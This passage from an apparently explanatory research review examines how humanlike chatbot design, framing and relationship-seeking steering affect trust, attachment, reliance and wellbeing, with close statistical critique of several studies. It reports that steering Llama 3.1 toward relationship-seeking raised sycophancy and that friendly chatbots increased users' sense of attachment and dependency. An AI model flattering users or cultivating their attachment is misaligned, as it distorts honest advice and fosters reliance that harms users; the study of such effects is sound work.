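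The results of the two experiments are compatible, although the chat experiment did not reproduce the pattern found in the reading experiment. That pattern had appeared only in comparison with a neutral description, and the chat experiment had no neutral chatbot because the researchers reasoned that any chatbot gives off some cues through its name and way of talking. In both experiments, framing hardly changed the difference in trust between humanlike and machinelike cues.

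Kai scored 0.54 points higher than InfoBot on parasocial interaction, a one-sided sense of relationship like the one viewers have with a television host. But it scored no higher on trust, credibility, perceived usefulness or intention to use. In the six-country experiment, too, humanlike design made the exchange more social without making people trust the system more.

A further analysis suggests that Kai created a stronger impression of a responsive partner, which was associated with 0.26 points more trust. But participants did not trust Kai more overall, so something else about its design may have reduced their trust. If so, the same humanlike design could raise or lower trust depending on how much a user values company and how much they value factual precision. The experiment did not measure that preference.

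The study did measure "AI competence," a combined score for people's knowledge of AI, use of it and attitude toward it. People with high scores rated the AI more favorably in both experiments, but the score did not reliably change the effect of either framing or design. This is some evidence against the common idea that experienced users are immune to surface features. But the combined score may hide more specific patterns, because a person can know a lot about AI and dislike it.

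The survey answers were also rather noisy. The researchers originally planned to exclude anyone who gave uniform answers in more than one block of questions, but this would have removed about three-quarters of the participants in each experiment. Before analyzing the data, they raised the threshold to five or more blocks. That was sensible, but careless answers tend to blur differences between groups, which makes a weak interaction easy to miss.

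### Beliefs planted before the chat

A short statement about a chatbot, given before people use it, can influence how they see it. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, tested this with chatbots for mental health support. Before a conversation of about half an hour, they told each participant that the chatbot cared about users, was manipulative or had no motives. 160 people talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and 150 talked to ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules.

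| Rated trustworthiness (1 to 7) | No motives | Manipulative | Caring | Caring minus manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 | +1.32 |
| ELIZA | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 | −0.19 |

The planted belief changed trust in GPT-3 but apparently not in ELIZA. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested each chatbot separately and didn't test whether the belief's effect differed between them. The effect was 1.32 points for GPT-3 and −0.19 for ELIZA, a difference of 1.51. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads gives a margin of error of about 0.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

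A more likely explanation is that ELIZA's ratings were already close to the minimum, so a warning about manipulation had little room to lower them. Rohrer and Arslan's point about scale ends applies here, but it explains only part of the result, because the caring description had plenty of room to raise ELIZA's scores and did not.

The contrast between GPT-3 and ELIZA also doesn't isolate humanlikeness. Participants rated GPT-3 as more human, with averages of 3.2 to 4.0 against 1.2 to 1.3 for ELIZA. But they also strongly agreed that ELIZA often said things that made no sense (6.1 to 6.6 out of 7, against 2.6 to 2.9 for GPT-3). Someone told that a chatbot cares can keep believing it during a coherent conversation, but probably not during half an hour of nonsense, so the belief may have depended more on the chatbot's capability than on its humanlikeness.

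People were more likely to believe a positive description of the chatbot than a negative one. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of those told it was caring believed this, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative saw it as malicious. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* gives the latter figure as 24%. In either case, most people who were told the chatbot was manipulative did not see it as malicious, so comparing the groups by what they were told probably understates how much a firmly held belief would matter.

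The researchers also described a feedback loop in which people who thought GPT-3 was caring wrote more positively and got more positive replies. The evidence is stronger for a negative loop, since both sides of the conversation grew more negative over time among people who saw the chatbot as manipulative. Among those who saw it as caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive on one of two measures, but the users' messages did not. These groups reflect what people believed after the chat, so an unpleasant conversation may have caused the suspicion rather than resulted from it.

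Telling people that a chatbot is like a person can also lead them to believe several things about it at once. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated two of these beliefs in experiments with 2,702 people, who read descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient (able to feel) did more to make people attribute a mind to it and show moral concern for AI, while describing it as autonomous (able to govern itself) did more to make AI seem threatening. Presenting a chatbot as a companion with its own intentions could therefore attract people by suggesting that it has feelings and alarm them by suggesting that it governs itself.

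In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether presenting language models in different ways changes what people do as well as what they say. The 470 participants either watched a video of under five minutes that presented the models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who watched the companion video rated language models as more humanlike than the other participants did (2.62 against 2.15 out of 7), but trusted the models' output less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

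Nine months later, another 604 people watched one of the videos or no video and answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently, half came with an explanation that contradicted the answer. For example, one answer was that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but the explanation was that the authorities had banned diving there.

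People's answers matched Theta's about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen. The companion video did not noticeably increase reliance, even though it again raised people's estimates of what language models can think and feel. The machine video changed how people treated contradictions. Those who had watched it agreed with Theta 87% of the time when the reply was consistent and 57% when it was not, a drop of 30 points, compared with 23 points across all participants. The interaction between video and consistency was significant (p = 0.012).

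People who watched the machine video attributed no fewer mental capacities to language models than people who saw no video, so the result doesn't show that people become more alert when a system seems less human. The video explained how the models produce text, and viewers may have read Theta's replies more critically because they understood this better. Greater suspicion of contradictions also didn't guarantee better answers, since half of the contradictory replies still gave the right answer.

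If the explanation caused the extra caution, the railway might be able to make passengers more careful by explaining how the chatbot writes its answers, while keeping the name Emma and the warm tone. But Chen and colleagues did not vary Theta's manner, so it is unknown whether the explanation would work as well when a friendly "Emma" makes the contradictory claim.

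## Month-long trials of relationship-seeking chatbots

Nearly all the experiments so far measured how people responded to a chatbot they had just met. A warm manner might matter more as users get to know a chatbot, or they might tire of the warmth. The best evidence comes from a British trial in which about 2,000 people talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, as a drug trial varies the dose. At high doses the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, talked about experiences it claimed to have had, and acted as if it was invested in the user. At low doses it was cold and formal.

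### Setting the dose

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces each word. Kirk and colleagues found a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that makes the replies of Meta's Llama 3.1 more relationship-seeking when added to the model's own numbers at one of the middle layers. The researchers multiply the vector by a strength, λ, before adding it. At +1 they add the whole vector, at +0.5 they add half, and at −1 they subtract it, which makes the replies colder. At 0 the model behaves as usual.

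To find the vector, the researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same message, but one was relationship-seeking and the other relationship-avoiding. A training procedure adjusted the vector, but not the model itself, until adding the vector made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

The trials used a steered model rather than simply instructing a chatbot to be friendly, because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. In simulated chats where the user asked for a different manner, such as "act more like a tool", the scores of instructed models dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25. A calibration study with 297 people also confirmed that users noticed the differences in steering strength.

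The dose, however, combines humanlike features, such as simulated emotion, with attempts to get close to the user, and it also makes the model more sycophantic. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of strengths. The trial can therefore show the effects of talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, but not how much humanlikeness contributes to them.

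### Four weeks of daily chats

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 adults, chosen to match the British population in age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory. Each of the 20 combinations had about 100 people, so each strength had about 400.

The chats lasted five to ten minutes. People with emotional topics talked about their health, career or relationships, while those with political topics debated British policy with a chatbot that argued for a proposal. The chatbot with memory received summaries of the person's earlier chats. About 91% of the people who started the four weeks completed them. In a separate study, 1,506 people had just one session, then answered more questions after about a month.

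The table compares the friendly versions (+0.5 and +1) with the cold ones (−0.5 and −1), and emotional topics with political ones. All figures are in points on a scale from 0 to 100, either averaged over the trial or measured at its end.

| Outcome | Friendly minus cold | Emotional minus political |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
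| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |

The chatbot's manner mostly changed how people saw it, while the topic of conversation had more effect on how much they relied on it and confided in it. A company that wants to limit reliance might therefore achieve more by restricting what its chatbot discusses than by making it colder. But reliance here includes wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice, and both come more naturally after a talk about a breakup than after one about rail subsidies.

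Engagement, attachment, the sense of having a friend and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking level of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the uncanny valley, although the suspicion account would also predict it. Ordinary chatbots are already fairly close to the peak. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the steered model at +0.28.

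### Liking fades while attachment grows

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the cold versions.

The chatbot's manner moderated the effect of repeated use in the strict sense. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the last, repeated use lowered the friendly versions' rating by about 3 points and raised the cold ones' by nearly 4. A one-session experiment would therefore have found nearly three times the advantage for the friendly versions that remained after four weeks. Ratings of helpfulness showed no such change. Companies commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of brief exchanges, which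 Kirk and colleagues think may lead them to overestimate how much friendliness users will want in the long run.

As a measure of attachment, participants rated every Friday how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher on average with the friendly versions, and it rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups. The weekly rise was 0.61 points larger for each additional unit of strength (p = 0.045). The friendly versions had an average strength of +0.75 and the cold ones −0.75, so the gap in sadness between them grew by about 0.9 points a week, or nearly 3 points from the first Friday to the last.

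Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern that researchers also study in gambling and drug use. The evidence that wanting grew steadily is weaker than the evidence that liking fell. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. On the first three Fridays they could expect to chat again on Monday, so the question meant something different on the last Friday. The growth in the gap between friendly and cold versions is also barely significant.

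Other studies have found parts of this pattern. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes one by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short chats with a social chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. The participants came to like it less and told it less about themselves. In another, by Chandra and colleagues, people who talked to chatbots about their feelings for five weeks grew more attached to them. Neither study compared a friendly version with a cold one, so neither can show that friendliness caused these changes.

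The British trial also measured attachment through behavior. At the end, the researchers told participants that they were about to shut down the chatbot's servers, and let participants either say goodbye to it or finish immediately for the same pay. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% chose to say goodbye. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately friendly version but also fairly common with the coldest one, so friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

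### Two risks, together and apart

Kirk and colleagues fitted one line to each person's ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and another to their sadness at the end of each week. For 23% of people, liking fell while sadness rose. The researchers call this a signal of dependency, but even small changes qualified, and none of these people received a diagnosis. Since sadness tended to rise in every group, the category largely picks out people whose liking fell, so it is not independent evidence of what the averages had already shown.

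The pattern was more common with the friendly versions and with emotional topics. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as how many people would have to get one version instead of the other for one more person to show the pattern.

| Comparison | People per extra case | Extra cases per 100 people | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly instead of cold | 23 | 4.3 | 1.28 |
| Emotional instead of political | 23 | 4.3 | 1.27 |
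| Friendly and emotional instead of cold and political | 11 | 9.1 | 1.70 |

The third column is 100 divided by the second. Kirk and colleagues write that the effect "strengthens considerably" when friendliness and emotional topics occur together, but these figures give no sign that each makes the other more harmful. The joint effect is roughly what two separate risks would produce. The separate effects of 4.3 and 4.3 add up to 8.7 before rounding, very close to the joint effect of 9.1. The separate odds ratios multiply to about 1.63 (1.28 × 1.27), not far below the joint odds ratio of 1.70.

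They would look much the same even if there were a large interaction. The first two comparisons are main effects, each averaged over the other factor. In a 2 × 2 experiment with groups of equal size, the two main effects always add up to the difference between the group with both features and the group with neither. The invented rates below show why.

| Invented share showing the pattern | Cold, political | Cold, emotional | Friendly, political | Friendly, emotional |
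|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risks simply add up | 20% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 29% |
| Only the combination is risky | 20% | 20% | 20% | 29% |

In both rows, friendliness and emotional topics each add 4.5 points on average, and together they add 9. But the interaction is zero in the first row and 9 points in the second. Multiplying the odds ratios hardly helps, because the product is 1.63 in the first row and 1.68 in the second, while the true joint ratio is 1.63 in both. Finding out whether friendliness is riskier in emotional conversations requires the rates in all four groups or a direct test of the interaction.

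Companion apps combine a friendly manner with personal conversation, so the joint figure of one extra case per 11 users is more relevant to them than one per 23, whether or not the two risks amplify each other.

Most of the interactions that Kirk and colleagues report involve time. They found that topic, as well as strength, interacted with time. Emotional chats were initially 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but this advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session. At that rate, emotional chats were about 1.6 points less engaging by the twentieth session. The gap in reliance between the two topics grew, from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Their models also included interactions of strength with topic and with memory, but the article draws no conclusions from these.

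### No clear benefit to wellbeing

After four weeks, people with friendly chatbots had about the same average emotional and social health as people with cold ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects, but an average over the general population could easily miss larger effects on a few vulnerable users.

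People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session to find out whether the emotional chats had done harm. Emotional health was about the same as in the one-session group after a month of emotional chats, but better after a month of political ones. The researchers suggest that the emotional chats did no direct harm, but that people missed an opportunity to feel better. However, they report the benefit of the political chats as 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. Such an interval should be roughly centered on the estimate, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

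A bigger problem with comparing a month of use with a single session is that Kirk and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool of volunteers but did not randomly assign them to the two studies. People who sign up for a month of daily chats may differ from people who sign up for a single chat. This also affects the comparison of goodbyes, where the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month, which implies a rate of about 28% after a single session. Repeated use may have created attachment, but people also have more reason to say goodbye to something they have used for a month.

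Two smaller trials did randomly assign some people to an activity without AI. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a news release from the University of British Columbia, reports that 296 new students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

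Guingrich and Graziano had people spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. With fewer than 80 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire for company or support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

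### What memory and friendliness changed

Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had little effect in the British trial. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's recall 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. But memory did not make the chatbot significantly more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it had no detectable effect on wellbeing. It did make the chatbot seem 3.0 points more like a friend and AI in general seem 4.5 points more conscious.

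Kirk and colleagues suggest that memory may have had weak effects because friendliness partly substituted for it. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a friendly version rated it 13 points higher for personalization than those with a cold one. If users already feel that a friendly chatbot knows them, real memory has less to add, which would be an interaction between strength and memory.

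The friendly versions also changed what people believed about AI in general. Participants who had used one found that AI *seemed* more conscious, and their answers were also 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI is *actually* conscious, has feelings and is aware of itself. Most participants still thought AI wasn't conscious. Their view of the chatbot as a friend or a tool, by contrast, formed within the first week and changed little after that.

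In the single-session study, the corresponding effect on belief in actual consciousness was only 0.9 points and not significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the belief takes repeated conversations to develop. But the participants with one session answered the questions a month after their chat, whereas the daily users answered on the last day. A single chat may have changed some people's minds for a week or two, and the effect could have faded before it was measured.

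### Voice, text and time spent

MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, with 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and independently to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive chatting.

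The first analysis suggested that a humanlike voice helps when use is light. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, but these advantages shrank with heavier use. A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), also linked voice to better wellbeing after adjusting for time spent using the chatbot.

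A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), dropped these findings. It reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of condition.

The first analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which was a weak point because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.6 and engaging-voice users 6.2. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while someone who talked to the engaging voice for that long was typical. If keen users tend to be lonelier already or grow more dependent, comparing people with equal minutes will make voice look better than text even if the type of chatbot makes no difference. Ratings of humanlikeness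 collected after a chat raise the same problem, because the type of chatbot can affect them too.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes has a similar weakness. The first version found that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, after adjusting for their loneliness at the start. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more.

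The trial's design could also have shown whether a voice matters more in personal conversations than in factual ones. The main models in the first version did not test this, because they included interactions between voice and time spent and between topic and time spent, but not between voice and topic.

### When anthropomorphism is the mediator

Guingrich and Graziano treated anthropomorphism as a mediator for the people in their trial who used Replika. They proposed that people who want company anthropomorphize a chatbot more, and that this leads the chatbot to have a greater impact on their social lives.

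The data fit the first step. People who wanted company more on the first day later saw Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). The three-factor theory predicts more anthropomorphism among people who lack company, but loneliness on the first day was almost uncorrelated with how humanlike Replika later seemed (0.03).

In the mediation model, each additional point of desire for company was associated with 0.54 more points of anthropomorphism, and each additional point of anthropomorphism with 0.30 more points of reported impact. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.16 points (interval 0.03 to 0.33), about 57% of the total association.

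The second step is much less convincing. Participants themselves rated the impact, meaning how much the chatbot had helped or harmed their social interactions and relationships. People who anthropomorphized Replika more reported a greater and usually more positive impact, but they did not score differently on a separate scale of social health. The word-game players are an even stronger reason for doubt. Some of them attributed human qualities to the games, and each additional point of anthropomorphism was associated with 0.31 points more reported impact, almost the same as for Replika. It seems unlikely that anthropomorphizing a word game improves anyone's friendships, so some people probably just give higher ratings to whatever a researcher asks about.

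*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) tested a longer chain of associations over a month. People who saw more agency in a chatbot had a stronger sense of a relationship with it. That sense was associated with more engagement, which was in turn associated with more attachment. The indirect association between perceived agency and attachment was significant in all four weeks. This is also mediation, so it doesn't show whether anthropomorphism changes the effect of anything the chatbot does.

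Another of its findings could help test that. Participants' perceptions of their own AI companions strongly predicted how they perceived the new chatbot in the study. People therefore seem to have a fairly stable tendency to anthropomorphize, which researchers could measure before the first chat, so that the trial could not influence it. In a trial like Guingrich and Graziano's, they could then check whether Replika affects loneliness more in people with a strong tendency than in those with a weak one.

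Researchers should also track what people do afterwards. Kirk and colleagues found that friendly chatbots increased people's stated intention to seek AI companionship. But four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, only 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had continued using the chatbot at all, while 62% of the word-game players had continued playing.

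## Surveys and meta-analyses

Many researchers who call anthropomorphism a moderator measure it without experimentally varying it. They ask people how humanlike a system seems, then check whether another link, such as the one between errors and trust, is stronger among people who gave high ratings. A railway, for example, could survey its passengers about its chatbot this way in a week, without building a second one.

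Suppose the survey found that trust fell more after errors among passengers who see Emma as humanlike. The railway could use this to predict which passengers are likely to lose trust after an error. It couldn't conclude that removing Emma's name and warm tone would reduce that loss, because the passengers who see Emma as humanlike may also be lonelier or more trusting than the rest, and either trait could be the real moderator.

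### Trust in a triage doctor

Researchers can learn more by randomly assigning the attribute and measuring the moderator beforehand. Chen, Wang and Qiu (2026), in *Who is more trustworthy?*, did this in the last of four experiments on medical triage, which directs patients to the right kind of care. They first asked 220 people about their attitude to AI, then showed them screenshots of a triage chat with either a human or an AI doctor.

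People with a favorable attitude to AI rated their trust in the human doctor at 6.19 out of 7 and in the AI doctor at 5.72, a gap of 0.47. Among the others, the ratings were 4.76 and 3.30, a gap of 1.46. The difference between the two gaps (the interaction) is 0.99 points and highly significant. People reported their attitudes before the chat and were randomly assigned a doctor, so each gap is a fair estimate of the doctor's effect in that group. But the researchers did not assign the attitudes. If skeptics prefer a human doctor because they are in poorer health, for example, improving their attitude to AI would not close the gap.

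In the third experiment, with 355 people, the researchers assigned both factors. The more humanlike AI had a photo of a real doctor, a name and an introduction in the first person. The plainer one also had a humanlike face, but it had no name and didn't call itself "I". The patient had either a sore throat and a cough, or symptoms that suggested HIV. Participants rated how close they felt to the doctor.

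| Closeness to the doctor (1 to 7) | Plainer AI | Humanlike AI | Effect of humanlike design | Human doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat and cough | 3.36 | 5.38 | +2.02 | 5.34 |
| Possible HIV infection | 2.91 | 3.98 | +1.07 | 5.64 |

Humanlike design had about half the effect when the complaint was sensitive. The two effects differ by 0.95 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.35, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

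The meaning of the closeness ratings is less clear. To measure closeness, participants rated whether the doctor could understand their feelings and empathize, but the anthropomorphism scale included almost the same questions. Part of the result may therefore reflect the overlap between the two scales.

Chen, Wang and Qiu also removed everyone who misidentified the doctor, which would include people who took the humanlike AI for a human. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if researchers keep everyone they assigned, and the people who identified the doctor correctly may differ between versions of the doctor.

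### Students far from home

*Exploring the role of generative AI in international students' sociocultural adaptation* (Ma, You and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 329 international students, recruited through three universities in China, in three rounds a week apart. In the first round, students reported how much they used generative AI and how humanlike it seemed, with items such as "AI seems to have its own will". In the second, they reported how readily they saw the positive side of stressful situations (positive reappraisal) and whether AI seemed to understand their needs. In the third, they reported how well they had adapted to local life.

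In the survey's model, using AI helps students adapt by encouraging reappraisal and by making them feel understood, and both links are stronger if AI seems humanlike. The predictor is the student's own behavior rather than an attribute of the AI, since the survey measured how much students used AI and not what the AI was like.

The interaction between AI use and anthropomorphism was 0.38 for reappraisal. For feeling understood, it was 0.27 in the results table and 0.25 in the text. All three figures have the predicted sign, but the reported effect sizes are inconsistent. The average link between AI use and reappraisal was 0.24. If these are standardized coefficients, as seems likely, the link is 0.24 + 0.38 = 0.62 among students one standard deviation above average in anthropomorphism, and 0.24 − 0.38 = −0.14 among those one below. AI use would then go with slightly less reappraisal in the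 second group. Yet Ma and colleagues report a positive indirect effect of AI use on adaptation through reappraisal in both groups, 0.27 and 0.12. They give the difference between these effects as 0.15, which lies outside their reported interval of 0.027 to 0.106.

Even if the arithmetic were correct, students who anthropomorphize AI may differ from other students in ways that explain the result. The three-factor theory predicts that people who lack company anthropomorphize machines more. A lonely student may ask a chatbot how to cope with homesickness, while a student with a busy social life asks it to fix an essay. AI use would then correlate more strongly with reappraisal among students who anthropomorphize, even if anthropomorphism itself had no effect.

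Ma and colleagues adjusted for number of local friends, age, sex, education, subject and time abroad. Adjusting for friends accounts for differences in average reappraisal between students with many friends and those with few, but not for the possibility that AI use helps students without local friends more. Testing that would require an interaction between AI use and number of friends, and the published model includes only the interaction between AI use and anthropomorphism.

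### Shoppers and digital presenters

On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, AI-driven digital characters present products in live video and answer viewers' questions. In *Understanding Consumer Purchase Intention in Virtual Live Streaming*, Ji (2026) asked 197 customers to recall their latest encounter with such a presenter and answer a single questionnaire. The model links a presenter's usefulness and responsiveness to perceived agency (the ability to think, plan and act), and its friendliness and empathy to perceived experience (the ability to feel). Both perceptions predict the intention to buy.

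Anthropomorphism strengthened the link between responsiveness and agency (interaction coefficient 0.191) and the link between usefulness and agency (0.151), both with p below 0.05. Responsiveness had an average coefficient of 0.173, so its link with agency would be about 0.36 among shoppers who found the presenter very humanlike and close to zero among those who did not. The interactions with friendliness and empathy were not significant. The abstract and discussion nevertheless state, without support from the results section, that anthropomorphism weakened the link between friendliness and perceived experience, and attribute this to the uncanny valley.

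These outcomes are an odd choice for a study of moderation, because someone who believes that a digital presenter thinks, plans and feels is already anthropomorphizing it. Ji's interactions therefore connect one measure of anthropomorphism with another. The intention to buy was the questionnaire's only outcome that wasn't a belief about the presenter's mind, and it had no interaction with anthropomorphism in the model.

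Using one questionnaire for everything creates a further problem, because some people rate everything generously, as some probably did in the Replika trial. A shopper who enjoyed the last broadcast may rate the presenter as useful, friendly, humanlike and clever without distinguishing between these qualities. The 28 correlations between Ji's eight scales all lie between 0.505 and 0.751. Even usefulness and the capacity for feelings, which have little to do with each other, correlate at 0.505. Ji ran two standard checks for this bias and concluded that it was not serious, but correlations this uniform suggest that the scales partly measure one general impression.

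A tendency to give high ratings inflates correlations but doesn't by itself create an interaction. If each person raises every answer by their own fixed amount, responsiveness and agency will seem more closely linked at all levels of anthropomorphism. A false interaction can still arise indirectly. Responsiveness and anthropomorphism correlate at 0.683 in Ji's data, so their product behaves rather like the square of either. If agency rises faster toward the top of the responsiveness scale, the interaction term will pick up part of that curve. Ji's model has no squared terms to distinguish the curve from a real interaction.

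### Tracing the signs in the investment study

The investment study by Reani and colleagues was much larger than Ji's, but its main analysis also relied on how humanlike each person found the chatbot. The full model includes the route from humanlikeness to perceived risk through cognitive trust and two other routes, and the three effects are not all in the same direction.

People who found the advisor more humanlike had more cognitive trust in it (+0.218 points for each point of humanlikeness), and people with more cognitive trust thought its advice less risky (−0.320). Through cognitive trust, humanlikeness was therefore associated with lower perceived risk. People who found the advisor more humanlike also had more affective trust in it (+0.401), but people with more affective trust thought the advice slightly riskier (+0.105, p = 0.048), so through affective trust humanlikeness was associated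 with higher perceived risk. The remaining direct link between humanlikeness and perceived risk was also positive.

The table splits the routes by self-reported financial knowledge. The affective trust row was calculated by multiplying the published coefficients, and the second step of that route was no longer significant once the model included knowledge.

| Change in perceived risk per point of humanlikeness | Little financial knowledge | A lot of financial knowledge |
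|---|---|---|
| Through cognitive trust | −0.093 | −0.060 |
| Through affective trust | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Direct | +0.042 | +0.161 |
| Sum | −0.02 | +0.13 |

The routes nearly cancel out for people who knew little, while among people who knew a lot, finding the advisor humanlike was associated with seeing slightly more risk. Across everyone, each additional point of humanlikeness was associated with 0.084 more points of perceived risk before adjusting for trust. According to the paper's abstract, anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk through both kinds of trust, and the indirect effect is positive among knowledgeable people. In the results, however, only cognitive trust reduces perceived risk, and it does so in both groups.

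The difference between the two direct links is borderline significant, with p-values from 0.049 to 0.084 across the versions of the model that Reani and colleagues tested. There is stronger evidence that knowledge weakened the link between humanlikeness and each kind of trust (p = 0.009 and 0.007).

People rated the advisor's humanlikeness, their trust and the risk right after the chat. According to the description of the procedure, they also rated their own financial knowledge then, so this supposed moderator may be partly a result of the conversation. A chatbot that explains investments clearly could leave people feeling well informed as well as trusting, and self-rated knowledge did correlate with affective trust (0.33) and perceived humanlikeness (0.26).

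Rating how humanlike an AI is after the event can produce a spurious interaction. Suppose 100 passengers get a correct answer from Emma and 100 get a wrong one, and each group has 40 easygoing passengers and 60 strict ones. Easygoing passengers score 90 on trust after a correct answer and 70 after a wrong one, while strict passengers score 50 and 30, so the error lowers everyone's trust by 20 points. After a correct answer, all the easygoing passengers and none of the strict ones describe Emma as humanlike. After a wrong answer, half of the easygoing passengers are annoyed and call it just a machine.

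| Invented average trust, by rating after the chat | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Apparent effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 90 (40 people) | 70 (20 people) | −20 |
| Not humanlike | 50 (60 people) | 40 (80 people) | −10 |

If the researchers had taken the ratings before the chat, both rows would show a loss of 20 points. Because they didn't, 20 easygoing passengers have moved to the bottom row, where their scores of 70 raise the average after a wrong answer from 30 to 40. As a result, the error seems to reduce trust twice as much among people who see Emma as humanlike.

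### Pooling hundreds of studies

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and looks for reasons why they differ. An influential one by Blut and colleagues (2021) covered 71 articles and 3,404 effect sizes on why customers anthropomorphize robots, chatbots and other AI, and what effects this has. Later researchers have cited it as evidence that perceived humanlikeness is a key step toward customers' other responses. But it relied on humanlikeness as customers perceived it, so its averages can carry the same bias as a single questionnaire, even though they combine thousands of results.

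Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, objected that such meta-analyses had no human benchmark. For instance, customers may respond better to a chatbot with a name, but they also respond better to human employees who give their names. Gelbrich's team therefore collected only studies that compared a machine with a person in a role such as selling or giving advice. They found 943 effect sizes in 327 studies, with about 282,000 participants.

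Each result is a correlation, which is negative when people responded worse to the machine. The overall average was −0.127, equivalent to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

| Pooled correlation | Robots | Chatbots | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | −0.167 | −0.122 | −0.105 |
| Perceived humanlikeness | −0.639 | −0.147 | −0.373 |
| Perceived warmth | −0.382 | −0.054 | −0.169 |
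| Perceived competence | −0.199 | −0.132 | −0.087 |

Seeming less human does not appear to be the main reason for the machines' disadvantage. Robots seem far less human and warm than chatbots, but their overall disadvantage is only slightly larger. The pooled correlations for customers' actual behavior, such as choosing or buying, were close to zero (−0.038 to −0.014) and not significant.

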